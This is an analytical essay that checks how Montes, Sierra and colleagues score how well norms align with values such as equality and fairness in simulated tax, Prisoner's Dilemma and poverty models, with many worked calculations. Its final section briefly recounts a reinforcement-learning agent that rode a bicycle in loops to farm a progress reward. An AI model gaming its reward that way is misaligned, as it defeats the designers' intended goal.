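$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\alpha \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_v\right) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\alpha \in G}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_v\right)$$

because both sides add up the same numbers and divide by how many there are.

Other rules don't have this property. Suppose a new norm makes a society more secure but less private, and α and β disagree about what each value means. α rates the change 1 for security and −1 for privacy, while β rates it −1 for security and 1 for privacy. A cautious group might want to judge the change by its worst aspect. Taking each person's minimum first gives −1 for both, so the average is −1, the worst possible score. Averaging over the two people first gives 0 for each value, so the minimum is 0, a neutral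 score (own calculation).

The average of the minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. Each person's minimum is at most her rating for any given value, so the average minimum is at most the average rating for that value.

With the median, the order of aggregation can even reverse the result. Suppose three people rate three values as (1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Taking the median for each person first gives 1, 1 and −1, whose median is 1. Taking the median for each value first gives −1, 1 and −1, whose median is −1 (own calculation).

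Averages also cause trouble if people weigh the values differently, as Sierra and colleagues expect them to. In the security example, suppose α cares only about security and β only about privacy. Each is then fully satisfied, and the average over people is 1. If α cares only about privacy and β only about security, the average is −1. Averaging over people first gives 0 for both values in both cases, and no later weighting can change that, because the averages no longer contain the information about who cares about what (own calculation).

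Montes and Sierra don't need to combine scores across people, because the designer chooses one function for the whole society. They still have to combine values, and the order of the calculation matters here too, because the score also averages over possible outcomes. Suppose the numbers from the security example now describe two equally likely final states, one with grades of 1 for equality and −1 for fairness, and the other with the reverse. Taking the minimum in each state and then averaging gives −1, whereas averaging each value over the states and then taking the minimum gives 0.

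The result of −1 is more informative for a designer who wants both values at once, because every possible outcome is terrible for one of them. This can't be seen from a minimum of 0, which would also be the result if both final states were neutral on both values.

### The product rule

For the combined goal of equality and fairness, Montes and Sierra multiply the two grades in each final state and then average over paths. They call this a demanding position, since the product is high only when both grades are high. For example, two grades of 0.8 give a product of 0.64.

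Multiplication needs a correction when both grades are negative, because the product would then be positive and a state that is bad for both values would count as good. They therefore reverse the sign in that case:

$$F(s) = \begin{cases} -f_{eq}(s)\, f_{fair}(s) & \text{if both grades are negative} \\ f_{eq}(s)\, f_{fair}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correction solves that problem but leaves another. The following grades illustrate it (own calculation):

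| Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

When fairness is at −0.5, raising equality from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the combined grade from −0.10 to −0.40. The state in the last row gets a higher combined grade than the one above it, even though it is worse for equality and no better for fairness. Under this rule, whenever exactly one grade is negative, raising the other lowers the combined grade.

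This probably did little harm in the tax model, because the rules the search found score well on both values, and when both grades are positive the product rises with each of them. It could mislead someone comparing two mediocre taxes. If neither tax does much for fairness, the product may be higher for the one that is worse for equality. Taking the minimum of the two grades would be similarly demanding but would avoid this defect, because raising one grade can never lower the minimum.

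The correction also covers only two values. If there are three values and two of their grades are negative, the product is again positive, so a designer would need a new rule for that case.

### How compatible are equality and fairness?

One can score the rules on each value separately and look at the lowest score, instead of merging the values. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree $d$ under a normative system if the system's score for every value in the set is at least $d$. Compatibility depends on the rules, so equality and fairness may be compatible under one tax system but not under another.

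They scored each set of optimal rules on the goals it had not been optimised for. They also searched for the rules with the highest minimum score, which appear in the last row.

| Rules optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | – | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | – | 0.56 |
| Product rule | 0.71 | 0.88 | – |
| Highest minimum score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

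Rules designed to promote only equality score −0.28 on fairness, but rules designed to promote only fairness still score 0.60 on equality. Montes and Sierra call the second result a purely collateral effect, since the uneven redistribution that keeps evaders poor also happens to narrow the distribution of wealth.

The score of −0.28 means that on average 3.6 of the ten evaders end up in the poorest group (own calculation), more than the two expected by chance. The score is negative only because the function puts the neutral point at five evaders.

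The best compromise reaches 0.74 on both values by splitting the society into two clusters, one above and one below a wealth of about 50, with the evaders in the lower one. Its fine of 85% is the highest of the four sets of rules, and its detection rate of 45% equals the highest. Even so, it scores lower on fairness than the rules optimised for the product, which have a detection rate of 31% and a fine of 77%. Montes and Sierra conclude that the norms aimed specifically at evaders are not the main way they are punished.

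They also concede that the compromise is arguably not much of an improvement on the product-rule result, and converting the scores back into their original units supports this. Compared with the rules optimised for the product, the compromise lowers the average Gini index from 0.145 to 0.13, but it also lowers the average number of evaders in the poorest group from 9.4 to 8.7 (own calculation). Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a small reduction in inequality matters compared with keeping another 0.7 evaders in the poorest group.

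Using the highest minimum score treats 0.1 on one scale as equal to 0.1 on the other, even though no one has considered whether they are equal. Montes and Sierra gave all state functions the same range to make values easier to compare, but a shared range doesn't ensure that equal numbers matter equally.

A different scale for equality would reverse the ranking. If the designer had used $1 - GI$ instead of $1 - 2\,GI$, the states would keep the same order on equality and their scores would still lie between −1 and 1. The compromise would then score 0.87 on equality and 0.74 on fairness, for a minimum of 0.74. The rules optimised for the original product would score 0.855 and 0.88, for a minimum of 0.855, and would therefore rank higher (own calculation).

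### Keeping the values separate

One way to avoid this dependence on scales is not to combine the values. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, treat each value as a separate objective in an adapted version of the tax model. Their algorithms search for the Pareto front, the set of solutions that no other solution beats on one value without losing on another. Stretching one scale doesn't change which solutions belong to this set. For instance, the compromise at (0.74, 0.74) is better on the first value and the product-rule result at (0.71, 0.88) is better on the second, however the scales are stretched, so a search that had found only these two would keep both.

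In practice, the algorithms only approximate the front, with varying accuracy. Of the four that Riad and colleagues tried, MOMBI2 was among the best with five values but did badly with two, where most of its solutions were worse than others on both values.

Someone still has to choose a solution from the front. Riad and colleagues let the agents vote by comparing norm parameters rather than values. Each agent picks a norm at random and votes for the solution that sets its parameter highest, using the parameter for her own wealth group if there is one. Taken literally, this rule means that an agent who picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on herself.

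The selected solution scores 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality. Both scores are higher than the 0.74 compromise, but the figures may not be comparable. Riad and colleagues use a randomly chosen number of evaders instead of ten. The printed detection rate is 92%, although their model description repeats the 50% limit, and the printed shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100% (own calculation). These numbers may be raw outputs that the program rescaled before using them, but the paper doesn't mention this. Riad and colleagues also give the equality-optimal rules from the earlier work a fairness score of 0, while Montes and Sierra report −0.28.

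The version with five values has similar problems. It adds three goals for particular groups: the richest want a large share of all wealth, group 4 wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the poorest want a low tax rate. Group 4's gain comes out at 1.05 times the whole fund, which is impossible if the group receives only part of it. The poorest group ends up with a tax rate of 71%. That group's goal also departs from the idea behind the measure, because it grades the tax rate itself rather than the state the tax leads to. Montes and Sierra had objected to this kind of direct judgement.

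In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues also assume that the regulator gives equal priority to all sets of values, and that the values are fixed in advance and never change.

### Learning the functions from people

All of this work relies on a designer to write the functions. Montes and Sierra hoped that future systems would derive them automatically from abstract values, and some recent work partly achieves this by learning them from people's judgements.

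Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, ask people which of two options is better aligned with a value. The options can be choices or the outcomes of a policy. When they are outcomes, the function learned from people's answers does the same job as a state function. The researchers test this approach on data about travellers' choices between train journeys.

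They fit the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into grades. If a function $A$ gives options $e$ and $e'$ the grades $A(e)$ and $A(e')$, the modelled probability that people prefer $e$ is

$$p(e,e') = \frac{\exp A(e)}{\exp A(e) + \exp A(e')}.$$

Equal grades give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. They therefore learn one shared function per value and sort people into groups, each with its own weights. A group's overall grade for an option is the weighted sum of the option's grades for each value. If the weights are positive, raising one grade with the others unchanged never lowers the sum, whereas it can lower the result under the product rule.

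Keeping several groups also prevents a misleading average. If half the population cares only about speed and the other half only about cost, averaging gives the two values equal weights, which describe nobody. More groups represent individuals better but make the description of the society longer and more repetitive, so the method searches for a small number of clearly different groups.

Before using such functions in an alignment score, someone would have to choose a zero point and fit the grades into the range from −1 to 1. The comparisons don't determine which state is neutral, because adding 10 to every grade leaves all the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model unchanged.

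The distances between grades are a more serious problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well a function fits by how often it agrees with people about which option is better. This measure ignores how much better the option is, but the alignment score is an average, so it depends on those distances. Suppose people rank three states as bad, middling and good. One function grades them −1, 0.5 and 1, and another grades them −1, −0.5 and 1, so both agree with every comparison. A safe norm always leads to the middling state, and a risky norm leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability. The risky norm scores 0 under both functions, but the safe norm scores 0.5 under the first and −0.5 under the second (own calculation), so the two functions rank the norms in opposite orders.

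The Bradley–Terry model partly constrains the distances between grades, but these distances reflect how reliably people prefer one option to another. If everyone agrees that one state is very slightly better than another, the model puts a large distance between their grades.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and grades whole trajectories, which correspond to paths. Unlike a function that grades only the final state, a function that grades trajectories can give different grades to two paths that end in the same state, such as one in which the evaders became poor because they were caught and one in which they were poor all along.

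## Deciding which paths the norm produces and how likely each is

A function for a value can grade any state or path, but the score also depends on which paths occur. A norm only limits which paths are possible, and the agents' behaviour determines which of those occur. For example, under a 20% tax with occasional audits, everyone might pay, or nobody might.

Sierra and colleagues assume for simplicity that all transitions are equally likely. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because norms make some states easier to reach than others and agents are rarely equally likely to choose each of their options. When the probabilities are known, they suggest giving less weight to improbable paths. They leave studying the effect of the assumption to future work.

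### Two meanings of "equally likely"

The effect can be large, partly because the assumption is ambiguous. Suppose an agent first chooses between action a, which improves the world by 0.5, and action b, which worsens it by 0.5. After a there is only one way to continue, and after b there are nine. None of the continuations changes anything further. This makes ten paths of two steps, one through a and nine through b, and the step-change score depends on how much weight the path through a gets (own calculation):

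| How the paths are weighted | Weight on a | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every path counts once | 10% | −0.20 |
| The agent chooses at random in every state | 50% | 0 |
| The agent chooses a 95% of the time | 95% | 0.225 |

The 2019 formula counts every path once, treating all paths as equally likely, and gives −0.20. A simulation in which the agent picks at random whenever she has a choice treats the options at each choice as equally likely instead, and gives 0. The two methods give the same score in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players have the same number of options in every round.

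Counting every path once lets a norm change the score by banning actions that make no difference. For example, a norm that banned eight of the nine continuations after b would leave only two paths and raise the score from −0.20 to 0. Having the agent choose at random in every state avoids this, but the result still depends on how finely the designer divides up the actions. If the model treated b as two separate actions with the same effect, the agent would take one or the other two thirds of the time, and the score would fall from 0 to −0.083 (own calculation).

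Equal weights also hide the effect of any norm that works by changing a probability. In the tax model, raising the detection rate from 1% to 50% neither adds nor removes a transition, since an evader can get caught or get away at either rate. If every transition counts equally, the score stays the same.

The final-state form doesn't have this problem, because it weights each path by its probability. For a path $p$ of $l$ steps, one can write that probability as

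$$\Pr(p) = \prod_{d=1}^{l} \pi\big(a_d \mid p_I[d]\big)\cdot \tau_N\big(p_F[d] \mid p_I[d], a_d\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the agents choose action $a_d$ in the state where step $d$ begins, and $\tau_N$ is the probability that this action leads to the state where the step ends. The norm directly changes $\tau_N$, for instance through the detection rate. It affects $\pi$ only if it removes options or the agents respond to it. If the agents remember earlier rounds, $\pi$ also depends on the path so far.

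### Players with strategies

In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra no longer have players in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose actions with equal probability. Instead, each player follows a strategy, a rule that picks the next action based on the game so far. Unlike norms, which come from outside, strategies belong to the agents. The players receive the untaxed payoffs, which are 6 each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. A game lasts ten rounds, and each score is calculated from 10,000 sampled paths.

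Sierra, Montes and colleagues study two kinds of play. In one, each player cooperates with a fixed probability in every round. In the other, only β does so, while α chooses at random in the first round and then follows one of three strategies. Under tit-for-tat, she copies β's previous action. Under "mostly cooperate", she defects only if both players have just defected, and under "mostly defect", she cooperates only if both have just cooperated.

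An alignment equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise her own alignment score by changing her strategy alone. If $e^*_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy and $e^*_{-i}$ the strategies of everyone else, then for every agent $i$ and every alternative $e_i$,

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{i}_{(e^*_i,\,e^*_{-i}),v} \;\ge\; \mathsf{Algn}^{i}_{(e_i,\,e^*_{-i}),v}$$

A combination has Pareto optimal alignment if no other combination raises one agent's score without lowering another's. If the game has a single round and the agents' preferences are the payoffs themselves, the alignment equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. The agents can care about different values. Montes and Sierra have not worked out under what conditions an alignment equilibrium exists.

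For equality, they grade the Gini index of the state reached after each round. For personal gain, their Equation 12 gives a round −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 if the player earns 0, 3, 6 or 9. If α cooperates with probability $p$ and β with probability $q$, α's average grade for gain is

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{gain} = \frac{4q - 2p - 1}{3}$$

Player α's own cooperation lowers her score, and β's cooperation raises it by twice as much. Each player therefore does best by never cooperating, so mutual defection is the equilibrium. It gives each player a score of −1/3, whereas mutual cooperation would give each +1/3 (own calculation).

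Montes and Sierra report these equilibria:

| Play | α's value | β's value | Reported equilibrium | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | equality | equality | both cooperate equally often | only if always or never |
| Fixed probabilities | gain | gain | both always defect | no |
| Fixed probabilities | gain | equality | both always defect | no |
| α reacts to β | equality | equality | α: tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; β always cooperates | yes |
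| α reacts to β | gain | gain | α: tit-for-tat or mostly defect; β always defects | no |
| α reacts to β | gain | equality | α: tit-for-tat or mostly defect; β always defects | no |
| α reacts to β | equality | gain | α: tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; β always cooperates | yes |

When α reacts and β doesn't, the value α holds determines the outcome, whatever β cares about. Montes and Sierra also point out that equality alone gives players with fixed probabilities a reason to act alike, but not to cooperate more.

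Some of the reported equilibria do not satisfy the definition. If both players cooperate 90% of the time, they choose different actions in 18% of rounds. If α switches to always cooperating, they differ in only 10%, and the equality score rises from 0.78 to 0.83 (own calculation). α therefore has a reason to deviate, which shows that cooperating with the same probability is not enough for an equilibrium. The pairs in which both players always cooperate or both always defect qualify, since they keep the players exactly equal.

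Tit-for-tat against constant defection isn't an equilibrium for gain either. Against tit-for-tat, a β who always defects scores −0.27, but one who always cooperates scores +0.27, because α returns the cooperation from the second round on (own calculation). Montes and Sierra observe that β's score for gain rises with her cooperation when α plays tit-for-tat. They may have included the pair because it produces the same rounds as "mostly defect", which is an equilibrium. The two differ only when β changes her behaviour, and checking for an equilibrium means considering such changes.

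These corrections don't change the main result, which is that the alignment score doesn't depend on the norm alone. All the scores for gain come from the same game under the same rules, yet two players who act alike can each get −1/3 or +1/3. The paper doesn't compare norms. Montes and Sierra leave taxes, fines and bans to future work, and expect the interesting result to be whether and how these shift the equilibria.

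### When agents respond to the norm

The three taxes from 2019 don't change the equilibrium when players seek gain. Under the incremental tax, a player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Under the one-third tax, defecting earns 6 rather than 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 0 if the other defects. Self-interested players therefore always defect under all three norms and have equal wealth, so every norm scores 0 by Equation 7. The incremental tax loses the lead for equality that it had when one player always took the same action and the other chose at random (own calculation).

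Other norms change which choice is best, and then a score based on the old behaviour can have the wrong sign. Suppose the authority fines every defection 4. If both players keep defecting out of habit, each goes from earning 3 per round to losing 1, so the fine appears to work against personal gain. But a player now earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does: 6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. If both players respond to the fine by cooperating, each earns 6 per round, twice as much as before (own calculation).

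A norm can have more than one stable response. If the fine of 4 applies only when a player defects alone, players do best to cooperate with a cooperator (6 instead of 5) and defect against a defector (3 instead of 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. By Equation 12, the norm scores +1/3 in one and −1/3 in the other (own calculation). To get a single score, the designer has to predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

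Montes and Sierra leave such responses out of their 2022 tax model. Since obedience and evasion are fixed in advance, the only chance events are the initial distribution of wealth and the detection of evaders. They say they did this to keep the example simple, and that the method also works with agents who make decisions in complex ways. They call the share of evaders arbitrary and expect the best norms to depend on which ways of reasoning a society's members use and in what proportions. Riad and colleagues criticise earlier work for ignoring differences between agents.

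The published tax rates make it possible to estimate how much fixed obedience matters. An evader pays only if she gets caught, and never more than she has. With tax rate $t$, fine $f$ and detection rate $c$, the share of her wealth she can expect to lose is

$$c \cdot \min(1,\; t+f)$$

and evading pays whenever this is less than $t$. The table applies this test to the four sets of optimal rules. It assumes that agents look one step ahead and care only about the average outcome. Evaders and honest agents receive the same share of the fund, so it doesn't affect the choice (own calculation).

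| Rules optimised for | Detection rate | Groups better off evading | Agents in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 44% | none | 0 |
| Fairness | 45% | 4 and 5 | 80 |
| Product rule | 31% | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 160 |
| Highest minimum score | 45% | 2, 3 and 5 | 120 |

Only the rules for equality would keep such agents honest. Under the rules for fairness, an agent in the richest group pays 66% of her wealth if she is honest but loses 45% on average if she evades. If everyone who would lose less by evading started to evade, there would be at least 80 evaders. At most half of them would fit into the poorest group, so the fairness grade could not exceed 0. The published score is 0.93, calculated with each agent's obedience fixed.

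A higher fine wouldn't help, because the two richest groups already lose everything if they get caught. Since the model caps the chance of detection at 50%, the threat of being caught can't deter agents who reason this way when the tax rate is above 50% (own calculation). The simulated taxpayers never reconsider whether to evade, so the search could choose such rates without increasing evasion.

If agents responded realistically instead of always obeying, the search would be much harder. It covers up to 50,000 candidate tax systems (100 in each of up to 500 rounds, own calculation), and each would need its own prediction of how the agents behave. One solution is to let agents learn during the simulation, but then the early steps of each path reflect habits they have not yet changed.

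Another solution is to accept only norms that agents would choose to follow. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) simulate a population in which successful norms spread and replace the others, leaving norms that are rational to follow. The researchers tested this method on simulated traffic, where the aim was coordination. Before anyone scores tax systems for equality or fairness, such a test could eliminate those that encourage evasion.

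A more recent approach starts from the behaviour the designer wants. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, study how to build an environment in which a learning agent pursues its own objective and still ends up acting in line with several moral values. The design relies on the agent adapting, since the incentives work through what it learns. But the designer has to know how the agent learns, and the host of an open platform may know nothing about the agents that use it.

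### Policy simulations with richer behaviour

The most developed attempt to apply this line of work to real policy deals with poverty and aporophobia, the rejection of poor people. *A norm optimisation approach to SDGs* (2022) proposes simulating how norms based on equal opportunity or social solidarity affect aporophobia. In its project plan, IIIA-CSIC proposes to compare Barcelona, Johannesburg and New York, then search for the best settings for norms with adjustable parameters. IIIA-CSIC also cites Montes and Sierra's 2021 work on searching for norms. Montes, Curto and colleagues describe the model in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) and choose Barcelona as the first case.

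Aguilera, Montes and colleagues report the first results in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024). They simulate 100 agents. The agents' ages, incomes, rents and other characteristics follow data from four districts of the city, supplemented by charities' information about homeless people and others missing from official records. Each run covers four months in 2,880 one-hour steps.

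The agents choose actions according to their needs, such as food, shelter and friendship. At each decision, an agent takes the available action with the highest total

$$\sum_{c} \mathrm{Imp}(c) \sum_{n \in c} \mathrm{Sat}(n,a)\cdot \mathrm{Urg}(n)$$

where $\mathrm{Sat}(n,a)$ is how well action $a$ satisfies need $n$, $\mathrm{Urg}(n)$ is how urgent the need has become, and $\mathrm{Imp}(c)$ is the importance of the category to which it belongs. Needs become more urgent over time unless the agent attends to them. An agent who needs food will want to go to the grocery shop, but can't buy anything if she has too little money. Work and sleep follow a fixed timetable, so most of these choices take place after 5 pm.

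Aguilera and colleagues use six norms based on actual policies. Each can be on or off, which gives 64 combinations, and they run each combination ten times. With the help of charities, they class three of the norms as non-discriminatory: unemployment benefit, a minimum income and housing for the homeless. They class the other three as discriminatory: fines for sleeping on the street or for minor crimes, prison for those who can't pay, and eviction of those who run out of money.

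Compared with having none of the six norms, the three non-discriminatory norms together lower the Gini index of wealth by 18.8%, and the three discriminatory norms together raise it by 20.8%. When each norm is applied alone, only unemployment benefit lowers the index. The minimum income and housing each raise it by about 3.5%, as much as the fines do, and prison for unpaid fines raises it by 18.3%. The classification therefore predicts the effects of the packages better than the effects of single norms. Aguilera and colleagues present their results as evidence that discrimination and inequality are correlated, but the packages also differ in whether they give money to poor people or take it from them. That difference could explain much of the contrast without discrimination.

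They report Gini indices instead of alignment scores. The lowest index, 0.405, comes from the combination of the three non-discriminatory norms, and the highest, 0.600, from the combination of every norm except unemployment benefit. The tax model's equality function, $1 - 2\,GI$, converts these to alignment scores of 0.19 and −0.20 (own calculation). Because the function is linear, the average index over the ten runs is enough to calculate the average grade.

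The agents in this model respond to norms much more than those in the tax model do. An eviction changes where an agent lives, and a fine can leave her unable to buy food, which changes what she does next. But a fine doesn't make sleeping on the street less attractive in advance, because agents choose actions based only on their needs and how well each action satisfies them. The simulation can therefore show how a fine harms the people who pay it, but not whether the threat of a fine deters anyone. Aguilera and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the rules and follows them perfectly, that enforcement is flawless, and that citizens have no influence on which policies apply.

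In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) later proposed a simulation of homelessness that would let agents learn. It is based on the capability approach, a theory developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum that judges a society by what people are able to do and be, instead of by their resources alone. The design uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results, in which each action has an explicit probability of leading to each possible next state.

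Their example is a person with access to a bicycle. Her abilities, the law, social expectations and the weather together determine the probability that she can cycle. Whether she then chooses to cycle depends on her needs and values. If society disapproves of cycling, someone who values conformity may walk even if it takes much longer, while someone who values stimulation may cycle anyway. In the path probabilities, the factors that determine whether she can cycle belong mainly to $\tau_N$, and her needs and values belong mainly to $\pi$. A norm can affect both.

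These agents act on their own values, which can differ from the value a designer wants to promote. Their values can also change. In the example, a careless cyclist who has an accident may come to care more about her health. The agents get short-term rewards from needs and long-term rewards from values, so someone who urgently needs shelter may still avoid social services because security matters more to her. Aguilera and colleagues plan to collect such priorities through questionnaires with homeless people, and to judge policies by whether they restore central capabilities such as good health or the ability to take a job. To judge policies this way with the alignment score, a designer would need a state function that grades what people can do as well as how much money they have.

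## Combining the steps of a path into one score

A simulated path passes through a series of states, and the designer needs one score for the whole path. Sierra, Montes and their colleagues have calculated this score in three different ways and called it alignment each time. The three scores can differ widely on the same path, and they don't always rank norms in the same order.

### Three scores under one name

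Suppose a state function grades every state on a path of $l$ steps. Let $f_0$ be the grade of the starting state, $f_1$ the grade after the first step, and so on up to $f_l$. For a single path, the three scores are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{step-change:} &\quad \frac{1}{l}\sum_{d=1}^{l}\frac{f_d-f_{d-1}}{2}\\
\text{path-average:} &\quad \frac{1}{l}\sum_{d=1}^{l} f_d\\
\text{final-state:} &\quad f_l
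\end{aligned}$$

The factor of one half keeps preferences between −1 and 1. Sierra and colleagues also allow preference functions that don't come from a state function, and these behave differently.

Two untaxed games of the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate the three forms. In both, α cooperates for all ten rounds and β defects exactly once, either in the first round or in the last. Both games end with 54 for α and 63 for β. The grade for equality is $1 - 2|x-y|/(x+y)$, which is 1 when the players have the same amount and −1 when one of them has everything. The starting state, where both have nothing, counts as equal (own calculation):

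| β defects in | Step-change | Path-average | Final-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −0.008 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Round 10 | −0.008 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The players are unequal for the whole game if a defection comes early, but equal for nine rounds out of ten if it comes late. Only the path-average score differs between the two games.

Montes and Sierra's path-average form from 2020 keeps the 2019 formula. Their preference function for equality is the grade used above, applied only to the state after each step, so the formula averages the quality of states instead of changes. They point out that other preference functions could still compare the states before and after a step. Their choice also changes the meaning of the scale, since a step from one perfectly equal state to another now gets a 1 instead of the 0 that stood for indifference in 2019.

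Their function for personal gain, Equation 12, gives grades that rise linearly with the player's earnings in a round, so her average over ten rounds is her total earnings divided by 45, minus 1 (own derivation). Her score for gain therefore depends only on her final wealth, unlike her score for equality, which depends on the order of the rounds.

The final-state form first appears in Montes and Sierra (2021), *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. They take the view of a policy-maker with long-term targets for a society, and their approach considers how good things are eventually and "does not worry about how it got there". They add that a designer could go back to averaging individual preferences, since the search for the best norms works with either score. In the 2022 article, they justify the final-state form on consequentialist grounds, because the last state is the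 ultimate consequence of the norms. They mention that one could instead grade every state on the path and take the average or the minimum.

Consequentialism gives a reason to grade states rather than rules, but it doesn't settle which states to count. A famine in the third year of a policy is as much a consequence of the policy as prosperity in the tenth, so a consequentialist could just as well count every state along the way. The policy-maker's argument for using the last state is better, and it is strongest when the society will stay in a similar state long after the simulation stops.

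### When step changes reduce to the final state

The step-change form looks at every step, but if the preferences are differences between grades, nearly everything cancels. Over three steps, the changes are

$$(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+(f_3-f_2)=f_3-f_0,$$

and the same happens over any number of steps. Averaging over all paths, weighted by their probabilities, gives

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\text{step}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_l]-\mathbb{E}[f_0]}{2l} = \frac{\mathsf{Algn}^{\text{final}}-\mathbb{E}[f_0]}{2l}.$$

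If two norms start from the same states and run for the same number of steps, $\mathbb{E}[f_0]$ and $l$ are the same for both, so the norm with the higher final-state score also has the higher step-change score (own derivation). The gap between the two norms' scores is $2l$ times smaller under the step-change score, or 20 times smaller for paths of ten steps.

The tax model shows what this does to published scores. In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra simulate paths of ten steps. Wealth that is spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about one third, so the average starting grade for equality is about 0.33. For fairness it is −0.6, the grade for evaders scattered at random. The published final-state scores then convert as follows (own calculation):

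| Rules optimised for | Equality: final-state | Equality: step-change | Fairness: final-state | Fairness: step-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | 0.031 | −0.28 | 0.016 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.013 | 0.93 | 0.077 |

The two sets of rules keep their order for each value, but the equality rules go from being misaligned with fairness to being aligned with it. These rules push some evaders into the poorest group, which counts as an improvement, but too few to reach the fairness function's neutral point. A designer who reports only the sign of the score would reach opposite conclusions with the two forms about whether the equality rules promote fairness.

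The agreement on rankings also holds only when each value is considered separately. Compatibility, for instance, depends on the lower of the scores for the two values. In the final-state form, the fairness rules score much higher on compatibility than the equality rules, with 0.60 against −0.28. In the step-change form, the equality rules score slightly higher, with 0.016 against 0.013. The two values start from different grades, so subtracting the starting grade changes their scores by different amounts.

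### When the steps don't add up

The cancellation depends on one condition. Going from $s$ to $s''$ by way of $s'$ must earn the same total preference as going there directly:

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s')+\mathsf{Prf}(s',s'')=\mathsf{Prf}(s,s'').$$

If this holds for all states, we can pick any state $r$ as a reference and define $g(s)=\mathsf{Prf}(r,s)$. The condition then gives $\mathsf{Prf}(s,s')=g(s')-g(s)$. Preferences therefore add up along every route exactly when they are differences between grades of states (own derivation). With such preferences, any path that returns to its starting point has a total of zero.

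Equation 7 from the 2019 paper meets the condition, because it subtracts one measure of inequality from another. Equation 10, which divides the change in a player's wealth by the larger of her old and new wealth, does not. Suppose her wealth goes from 1 to 2, then to 4, and then back to 1. The preferences are

$$\frac{2-1}{2}+\frac{4-2}{4}+\frac{1-4}{4}=\frac12+\frac12-\frac34=+\frac14.$$

She has what she started with, yet her score for the three steps is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she goes the other way, from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, the total is −1/4 (own calculation).

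This happens because splitting a change into smaller steps makes it count for more. A rise from 1 to 4 counts as 0.75 in one step but as 1 in two doublings. A fall from 4 to 1 counts as −0.75 in one step but as −1 in two halvings. A path therefore scores well if it rises gradually and then falls suddenly, and badly if it rises suddenly and then falls gradually.

This can reverse the ranking of two norms. Suppose one norm takes the player's wealth round the loop of 1, 2, 4 and 1, while another keeps it at 1 for two steps and then raises it to 1.2. The second norm leaves her richer, so it has the higher final-state score under any function that rises with wealth. But its step-change score by Equation 10 is 0.056, lower than the loop's 0.083 (own calculation).

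In the original game wealth never falls, so no such loop can occur. One could occur under a norm that takes money people already have, such as a wealth tax or a large fine. A designer who wants to measure proportional growth can avoid the problem by using logarithms. If wealth always lies between 1 and 4, the preference $(\ln x'-\ln x)/\ln 4$ gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the three steps, which sum to zero. Equations 8 and 9 contain the same fraction as Equation 10 and have the same problem.

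### The parallel with reward shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, met the same problem earlier. Designers often speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward over and over.

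Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when extra rewards are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The extra reward for a step should be a difference in potential, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formula as

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Adding rewards of this kind never changes which ways of acting are best. Apart from rescaling the original reward by a positive factor, it is also the only safe kind of change if one assumes nothing further about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best policies as they were.

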